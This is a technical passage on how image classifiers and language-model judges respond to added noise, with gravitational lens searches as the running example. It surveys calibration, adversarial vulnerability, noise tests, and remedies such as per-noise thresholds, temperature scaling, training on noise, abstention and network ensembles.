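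Hekler and colleagues found a similar effect in EVA. Temperature scaling fitted on clean photographs raised its ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and 0.034 at severity 5. EVA was also underconfident on clean images, so the same explanation probably applies.

Internal confidence can be uninformative, even in a larger model. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an almost constant internal confidence of about 0.999 on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs. Ferdous used one set of food photographs and one prompt per model for stated confidence, so the near-constant stated confidence of 0.90 and the success of internal confidence may not apply to other tasks.

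### Why random noise can miss adversarial weaknesses

An adversarial attack calculates a small change to an image that makes a network misclassify it. A network can withstand heavy random noise and still be vulnerable to such a change. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained networks to separate pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and found an attack that worked on about 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each image where the attack had worked.

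| Maximum length of the random changes, compared with the smallest attack found | Vulnerable images misclassified at least once in 2,000 tries |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 2.6% |
| 10 times | 41% |

The reason is geometric. Suppose the boundary between two classes is flat near an image and lies at a distance ε. Gaussian noise of level σ on n pixel values has a typical length of σ√n, but its component in any single direction, including the direction straight to the boundary, has a standard deviation of only σ. The chance of crossing the boundary is therefore

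Φ(−ε/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is a third of ε, the noise crosses about once in 740 tries. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so that noise is about 18 times as long as the smallest attack. Nearly all of its length lies in directions that do not bring the image closer to the boundary.

Sutton and colleagues prove a similar result for random changes drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ around the image. The chance of crossing a flat boundary is at most

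½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For δ = 10ε and n = 3,072, this is about one in ten million, so 2,000 tries should expose at most about one vulnerable image in 5,000, but the measured share was 41%. Real boundaries are therefore easier to cross than the flat model predicts, perhaps because they curve or because the attack did not find the shortest route. The measurements still support the main point, particularly for larger images. Random changes up to ten times the length of the attack fooled a ResNet50 on only 2.5% of vulnerable ImageNet photographs, which have about 150,000 values each.

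The argument requires typical images to lie some distance from the boundary. Sutton and colleagues also construct a case in which that distance shrinks towards zero as the number of pixels grows, and in that case random noise has a fixed chance of changing the class.

A noise test can miss the lookalikes that a classifier mistakes for events. In a gravitational lens search, for example, an arc-like companion galaxy is a specific pattern of pixels that white noise almost never reproduces. The test can also miss deliberate attacks, which matter when people control the images, though not in a lens search.

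### A noise test for language-model judges

Organisations increasingly use language models as judges to label or grade material in place of people. In *Noise-Response Calibration*, Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026) propose screening such a judge by checking that its performance falls as its input gets noisier. For tables of numbers, they add Gaussian noise scaled to the spread of each column. For text, they drop words, swap letters and insert typing errors. The judge repeats the task five times at each noise level, and the tester fits a straight line to its performance against noise level. The judge passes only if the slope is significantly negative at the 5% level.

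With GPT-5-mini as the judge, accuracy fell significantly on all four text collections but on only 49 of 138 tabular classification tasks. Performance also fell on 5 of 21 numeric prediction tasks. Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that a judge unaffected by noise may be relying on memorised associations or weak cues. In a follow-up on clean data, median accuracy was 0.62 on the unaffected classification tasks and 0.69 on the others, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.04 to 0.19, so there may be no difference.

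The count of 49 may also be too high. It includes tasks that responded to either of two kinds of noise, one independent between columns and one correlated, and 17 responded to only one kind. If noise affected none of the 138 tasks, two separate tests at the 5% level would still flag about 13 by chance.

Like the image test, the method uses a series of noise levels, repeated draws and a fitted slope similar to the one Sensie reports. The slope is also misleading in the same way when accuracy does not change with noise in a straight line. Accuracy can rise over part of the range and still give a negative overall slope, so passing does not show that accuracy declines steadily.

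The image test examines the scores a classifier gives once noise has hidden the event, while the judge test checks whether the judge was using the information that the noise damages. A flat line in the judge test may mean that the judge is robust, was guessing from the start, or does not need the noisy columns. A falling line does not show how confident the judge is, because the test measures only performance. Networks A and B would probably both pass the judge test, since heavy noise lowers the balanced accuracy of each to 50%.

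## Changing how a classifier responds to noise

The easiest remedies change how a search uses a network's scores without changing the network. Retraining the network takes more work, and training several networks takes even more. No remedy restores an arc that noise has erased, so each one has to be judged by how it affects false positives and the detection of lenses that are still partly visible.

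### A threshold for each range of S/N

A search with a single threshold treats a score of 0.99 the same whether the image is grainy or sharp. A tester who sorts the images by S/N can set a higher threshold for the grainy ones. The table shows the thresholds at which the known-pattern model's fixed detector keeps 0.1% of non-events.

| Noise, as a multiple of the clean level | Threshold, in log-odds | Completeness | False candidates per true one, if one image in 1,000 is an event |
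|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 82% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 14% | 7 |
| 4 | 41 | 1.8% | 55 |
| 10 | 116 | 0.4% | 280 |

The last column shows why the false-positive rate should not be the same in every range. At ten times the noise, inspectors would check about 280 false candidates for each true one. It is more efficient to raise the thresholds in the noisy ranges until the weakest candidates in every range are equally likely to be real.

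This remedy works on scattered scores and on confident acceptance, as long as the tester saved the log-odds. It can also help with confident rejection when noisy lenses still score higher than noisy non-lenses. For example, if the lenses score around 0.1 and the non-lenses around 0.001, a lower threshold for noisy images recovers the lenses, but no threshold can separate them if both score around 0.001.

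In a real search, nobody knows the S/N of an arc before finding it, so the ranges have to use something measurable in every image, such as the noise in an empty patch of sky and the brightness of the nearer galaxy. To confirm the result, the tester sets the thresholds on half of the test images and repeats the noise test on the other half with fresh noise. With 10,000 non-events in a range, a rate of 0.1% means about 10 ± 3 false positives, so smaller samples reveal only large errors.

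### One temperature per noise level

Temperature scaling divides a classifier's log-odds by a number, T. In the low-light test of small vision-language models, fitting T on clean images made calibration worse. The remedy is to fit T separately at each noise level. For the fixed detector, the right T is the square of the noise multiple, so it is 4 at twice the noise and 100 at ten times the noise. Dividing by this T turns the detector's scattered scores into the uncertain scores that the ideal detector gives.

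Dividing every image's log-odds by the same temperature T does not change their ranking. If T is 5, log-odds of 10 and 20 become 2 and 4, in the same order. Every threshold on the new scores therefore selects the same images as some threshold on the old ones. Using a different T at each noise level can change how images from different levels rank against each other, though not the order within a level. A noisy image with log-odds of 20 and a T of 100 drops to 0.2, below a clear image with log-odds of 6 and a T of 1.

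After this correction, one threshold can be used for the whole search. With a threshold of 0.99 on the corrected score, before any adjustment for the base rate, the detector keeps 80% of events at the clean noise level, 10% at twice that noise and almost none at four times. The search becomes less complete because some noisy events no longer stand out enough to be worth an inspector's time.

Temperature scaling is a weak remedy for confident rejection because it can't move a score from below 0.5 to above it. For example, dividing log-odds of −6 by 60 gives −0.1, or a score of 0.475, which looks uncertain but is still below 0.5. Raising scores above 0.5 also requires adding a constant, like the second number in the correction that Franck and colleagues used.

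A fixed temperature also cannot stop confidence from growing with the size of the input, as Hein and colleagues point out. In the earlier ReLU network example, the event score reached 0.998 at a noise level of 300. With T = 10, it would still reach 0.998, but at a noise level of 3,000.

To check the fit, the tester repeats the noise test at levels between those used for fitting. For example, if the fixed detector's temperatures were fitted at four and ten times the noise, a straight line between them gives a T of 58 at seven times the noise, but the correct value is 49. The signed gap between confidence and accuracy shows whether such errors matter.

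### What noisy training images teach

Retraining can change how the classifier ranks images, so it can recover lenses that the other remedies cannot. The least drastic way to retrain is to add more kinds of non-lens to the training set. *Reducing False Positives in Strong-Lens Searches with Generalized-Mean Consensus of Machine-Learning Ensembles* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set for the Kilo-Degree Survey that combines the approaches of Networks A and B. Of its 45,000 non-lenses, 30,000 are the same luminous red galaxies that host the simulated lenses, and the rest are lookalikes such as spirals, mergers and edge-on disks.

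In this training set, a large red galaxy appears in every lens and in at least two-thirds of the non-lenses. Its presence alone therefore multiplies the odds of a lens by at most 1.5, adding at most about 0.4 to the log-odds. A network trained on this set should be less likely than Network B to treat the loss of the galaxy as strong evidence against a lens.

Training on a wider range of non-lenses is meant to help a network reject lookalikes, but the effect on noisy images is hard to predict. Vincken and colleagues suggest adding the false positives unique to each Euclid network, such as rings and spirals for three networks and bright ellipticals for another. The shared collection of non-lenses had 2,578 labelled spirals but only 61 ring galaxies. If many of the added images are faint or grainy, the network may learn to treat grain as a sign of a non-lens and begin to reject noisy lenses.

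Adding noisy images to the training set gives more direct control over how the classifier responds to noise. Once noise has made the classes indistinguishable, the best the classifier can do is give every noisy image the same score, equal to the share of them labelled "lens".

| Noisy images added to training | Best score once nothing distinguishes them |
|---|---|
| 1,000 lenses and 1,000 non-lenses | 0.5 |
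| 1,000 lenses, 1,000 non-lenses and 8,000 images of pure noise labelled "non-lens" | 0.1 |
| 8,000 images of pure noise labelled "non-lens", and nothing else | 0 |

Training a network on noisy copies of images from both classes pushes it towards uncertain scores on noisy images, whether it previously gave confident rejections or false positives. The copies also include partly hidden arcs, which may improve completeness at moderate noise. The main risk is that the network learns to rely on features that remain visible through the noise, such as the brightness of the central galaxy. To prevent this, both classes need to contain the same kinds of central galaxy.

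Training on pure noise labelled "non-lens" pushes the network towards confident rejection. This removes false positives caused by scattered scores or confident acceptance, but it can also remove faint lenses. In the known-pattern model, an ideal detector trained on equal numbers of events and non-events at twice the clean noise gives 16% of the events a score below 0.5. Adding nine more pure-noise images for each non-event lowers the log-odds of every image by ln 10, or 2.3, and raises that share to 56%.

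A training set that includes pure noise only at high noise levels lowers the scores of grainy images but not clear ones, so a single threshold misses lenses in grainy images. A lower threshold would undo the shift only if it were the same for all images, as it is in a correction for the base rate. The tester can reduce the risk of missing these lenses by adding training images of lenses with faint but visible arcs at the same noise levels, so that grain appears in both classes.

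Choosing which faint lenses to label as lenses has a similar effect. Li and colleagues added no extra noise because their simulations already included realistic noise. They kept a simulated lens if the arc's brightest pixel was at least 5% as bright as the galaxy's, or if part of the arc had an S/N above 5. They acknowledge that this lowers completeness for faint lenses but gives a purer sample. Few, if any, of the training images labelled "lens" had an invisible arc, so training favoured low scores for galaxies without visible arcs.

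After retraining, the noise test should include levels beyond those in the training set and a second type of noise, such as correlated noise. Completeness should be checked separately in each S/N range, because averaging faint lenses with bright ones can hide a loss among the faint ones.

### Lowering confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues used noise images with no label at all. They added a term to the training loss that penalises confidence on such images:

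total loss = cross-entropy on real images + λ × mean of ln(highest class score) on noise images.

For a two-class network, ln(highest class score) is −0.01 when the event score is 0.99 or 0.01, and reaches its minimum of −0.69 at 0.5. Training therefore pushes the scores of noise images towards 0.5. Hein and colleagues set λ to 1 and filled half of every training batch with noise images. They call this method confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA).

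Their second method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), alters each noise image to make the network as confident as possible, then trains the network to be less confident on the result. ACET alters the image in 40 small steps, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 in total on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares both methods with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, where a confidence of 0.1 means equal scores for all ten classes.

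| Measure | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate on real test images | 8.87% | 8.87% | 8.44% |
| Mean confidence, real test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Mean confidence, noise images | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Mean confidence, adversarially chosen noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| Mean confidence, photographs from CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

CEDA lowered the classifier's confidence on the kind of noise used in training, but small, deliberate changes to that noise raised it again. ACET largely prevented this. Neither method made any difference on CIFAR-100, whose photographs show other kinds of object, so a lens finder trained this way would probably still be confident about spirals that resemble lenses.

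ACET delays the growth in confidence as inputs are scaled up, but doesn't prevent it. The median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

The loss in completeness is unknown. Error rates on clean images hardly changed for CIFAR-10, and on handwritten digits they rose from 0.51% to 0.74% with CEDA and 0.66% with ACET. But none of these tests used faint objects, and their smoothed noise images differed from a galaxy image with fresh Gaussian noise added. The penalty may pull the scores of moderately noisy lenses towards 0.5 along with those of pure noise, which would put the lenses below most search thresholds. A tester should therefore repeat the original noise test on labelled lenses and non-lenses.

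### An extra class that outgrows the others

In another approach, PreLoad, Rashid and colleagues add a third class, "none", and train it on 300,000 miscellaneous photographs. An ordinary extra class would have the same weakness as the original ones, because its raw value would also grow in proportion to the features. PreLoad instead makes the new class's raw value depend on the squares of the features, with positive weights, so it eventually exceeds the others if the features keep growing.

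For example, suppose that at noise level σ the raw value for "lens" is 0.02σ, the value for "non-lens" is 0, and the value for "none" is 0.001σ² − 5. At a noise level of 30, "none" gets less than 1% of the total probability. It overtakes "lens" at about 81, and at 300 it gets nearly all of the probability.

Rashid and colleagues tested this on random images multiplied by 10,000. They set a confidence threshold that kept 95% of real CIFAR-10 images and counted how many of the multiplied images also passed.

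| Method | Multiplied images that passed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100% |
| Training for low confidence on miscellaneous photographs | 100% |
| Plain "none" class | 20%, with an error of 20 points |
| PreLoad | 0% |

The third result is an average over five training runs. The average would be the same if one run let every image through and the other four let none through, so a tester who trained only once could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

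PreLoad could fix scattered scores, confident acceptance and confident rejection where large inputs cause them. Labeling an image "none" keeps it separate from both lenses and ordinary galaxies, but the classifier may also give this label to damaged images that are still readable, which would reduce completeness. On CIFAR-10 images with increasing damage, the ordinary network had the worst calibration and the plain "none" class had the second worst. PreLoad did better, especially when the researchers added it to an already trained network, but training for low confidence did best. To see the risk to completeness directly in the noise test, the tester can plot the share of lenses with still-visible arcs that the classifier labels "none".

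### Rewarding abstention

Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict rewards. For each image, the network estimates the reward for choosing each class and for abstaining. A correct class earns +1, a wrong one −4, and abstaining 0, and the system takes the option with the highest estimate. If the network reverts to a constant for unfamiliar images, that constant is the average reward of each option. With ten equally common classes, guessing any class earns

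0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

on average, so abstaining is best. As the researchers added noise to CIFAR-10 images of cars, the estimates moved towards −3.5 and the network abstained more often. A standard classifier almost never abstained. The pattern held on three other collections with natural changes in the images, and the reward-trained networks earned more than the standard ones as the images became less familiar.

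For comparison, Kang and colleagues fitted a classifier's temperature on each altered test collection, using information that a real system would lack, and calculated the best rule for abstaining. With a calibrated score p, choosing a class earns p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4 on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.8. The reward-trained networks came closer to this ideal classifier than to the standard one. The researchers do not claim that their method beats other ways of abstaining.

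In a lens finder with a balanced training set, either answer would earn an average of 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 on an unreadable image, so the network should abstain. With one lens in 1,000 training images, answering "non-lens" would earn an average of 0.999 − 0.004 = 0.995, so the network should reject the image. The same rewards can therefore produce an uncertain response or confident rejection, depending on the class shares. The method also relies on reversion, which Network B's noise results do not show. To check whether the method works, the tester repeats the noise test and plots the share of abstentions separately for lenses and non-lenses. Any lens on which the network abstains counts as missed unless someone follows it up.

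Bakhshi Germi, Rahtu and Huttunen (2021), in *Selective Probabilistic Classifier Based on Hypothesis Testing*, base abstention on repeated runs. Their network draws its weights partly at random, so each run gives slightly different scores. After n runs, the program compares the mean scores of the top class and every other class:

Z = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁²/n + σ₂²/n),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the means and σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations. If any comparison gives too small a Z, the program abstains. Under Gaussian noise, the area under the curve of true against false positives was 0.38 on CIFAR images, compared with 0.35 for a simple threshold on the score. On objects cut out of everyday photographs, it was 0.22 compared with 0.14.

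Part of this advantage may come from rounding. The areas cover only the range in which each method gives a usable answer, and the simple threshold stops at a score of 1. A threshold on the log-odds could go further. The Z value also depends on the number of runs. If two classes have mean scores of 0.51 and 0.49, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, Z is 0.45 after 10 runs and 4.5 after 1,000. The second result shows that the means differ, but the classifier still scores the two classes almost equally on average.

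### Combining several networks

Li and colleagues combined seven lens finders so that one low score acts almost as a veto. Their generalised mean is

P = [(p₁^r + p₂^r + … + p₇^r) / 7]^(1/r), with r = −0.5.

The negative power in the generalised mean gives small scores a large weight. Keeping 90% of known lenses required a threshold of 0.66 with the arithmetic mean and 0.55 with the generalised mean.

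| Scores from seven networks | Arithmetic mean | Generalised mean |
|---|---|---|
| Six at 0.95, one at 0.5 | 0.89, kept | 0.86, kept |
| Six at 0.95, one at 0.01 | 0.82, kept | 0.19, rejected |
| All at 0.5 | 0.5, rejected | 0.5, rejected |

A network that confidently rejects noise makes the whole group reject noisy images, while an uncertain one hardly changes the combined result. Combining networks with scattered scores helps only if their scores scatter differently. If each of the seven networks scores 38% of noisy non-lenses above 0.99, and their errors are independent, all seven will score only about 0.1% of those images that high. That would reduce the 38,000 noisy false positives in the million-galaxy example to about 110. If the same noise patterns mislead all seven, the 38,000 remain.

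On real images, the networks' errors differed enough for the combination to help.

| | Best single network | Arithmetic mean of seven | Generalised mean of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives among 1,000 non-lenses | 16 | 11 | 7 |
| Candidates among 146,960 luminous red galaxies | 2,715 | 1,611 | 1,373 |
| Candidates among 3.9 million bright galaxies | 69,843 | 29,460 | 21,472 |

The third row is the best evidence, because the first is based on a handful of galaxies and the team chose r to minimise the count in the second. But the third row's thresholds come from 111 known candidates among luminous red galaxies, and the completeness for other bright galaxies could be below 90%. On simulated test images, the combination had no clear advantage over the best single networks. None of these tests added noise, so a team that wants to use the method against noise has to run the noise test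 on the combined score.

The Euclid search takes the opposite approach and passes on the highest-ranked images from each of five networks. Vincken and colleagues measured the benefit on a patch of sky with 627 probable or definite lenses. The best network's top 2,000 images contained 422 of them, and the top 2,000 from all five networks together contained 569. But the five lists can hold up to 10,000 images, and the best network's top 10,000 contained 534, so the gain for a similar amount of inspection was about 35 lenses.

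Averaging the networks helps because they rank different kinds of lenses highly. Two ranked lenses with wide arcs highly, one ranked fainter systems higher, and another ranked brighter ones higher. All five gave lower ranks to lenses whose nearer galaxy is a disk, and adding more networks that do the same would not recover them. A very short list was purer when ranked by one of the networks alone than by the average of all five.

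Pooling lists preserves completeness if one network confidently rejects noisy lenses but another still recognises them. However, a network that gives noisy images scattered scores or confidently accepts them can fill its whole list with noise, and pooling doesn't remove those false positives. Each network therefore needs its own noise test before its list is pooled.

The 2019 lens search used both kinds of network that Jacobs and colleagues compare, because each kind's training set covered gaps in the other's. Requiring a high score from both means that rejection by a network like Network B is enough to exclude a noisy image, even one of a faint lens that a network like Network A would have kept.

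### Abstaining or rejecting

A search can discard a noisy image or set it aside for a person to review. Let p be the probability that the image contains an event, corrected for the real base rate, and h the chance that a reviewer would recognise the event. If a review costs R and a missed event costs M, a review is worthwhile when

p × h × M > R.

The table uses imaginary values to show how many times the cost of a review a missed event must cost before abstaining pays.

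| Case | p | h | Break-even value of M/R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy with no visible arc | 0.001 | 0.02 | 50,000 |
| Galaxy with a possible faint arc | 0.05 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Unreadable galaxy, with a deeper image available | 0.001 | 0.9 | 1,100 |
| Unreadable medical scan that staff can repeat | 0.02 | 0.9 | 56 |

Rejecting an unreadable image is almost always right. In the million-galaxy example, 100,000 images are unreadable, and 100 of those contain lenses. Inspecting all 100,000 at five seconds each would take about 139 hours and reveal about two lenses. Galaxies with a possible faint arc should go on a separate list, because a classifier that rejects images as confidently as Network B would discard them along with the unreadable ones.

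In the last two cases, R is the cost of a new image and its inspection. For the scan, missing a disease could easily be worse than 56 repeat scans, so the classifier should abstain and the clinic should scan again. A lens survey can rarely order a new exposure for one galaxy in a thousand, but it can keep the rejected images' log-odds and noise levels and score those galaxies again when deeper images arrive.
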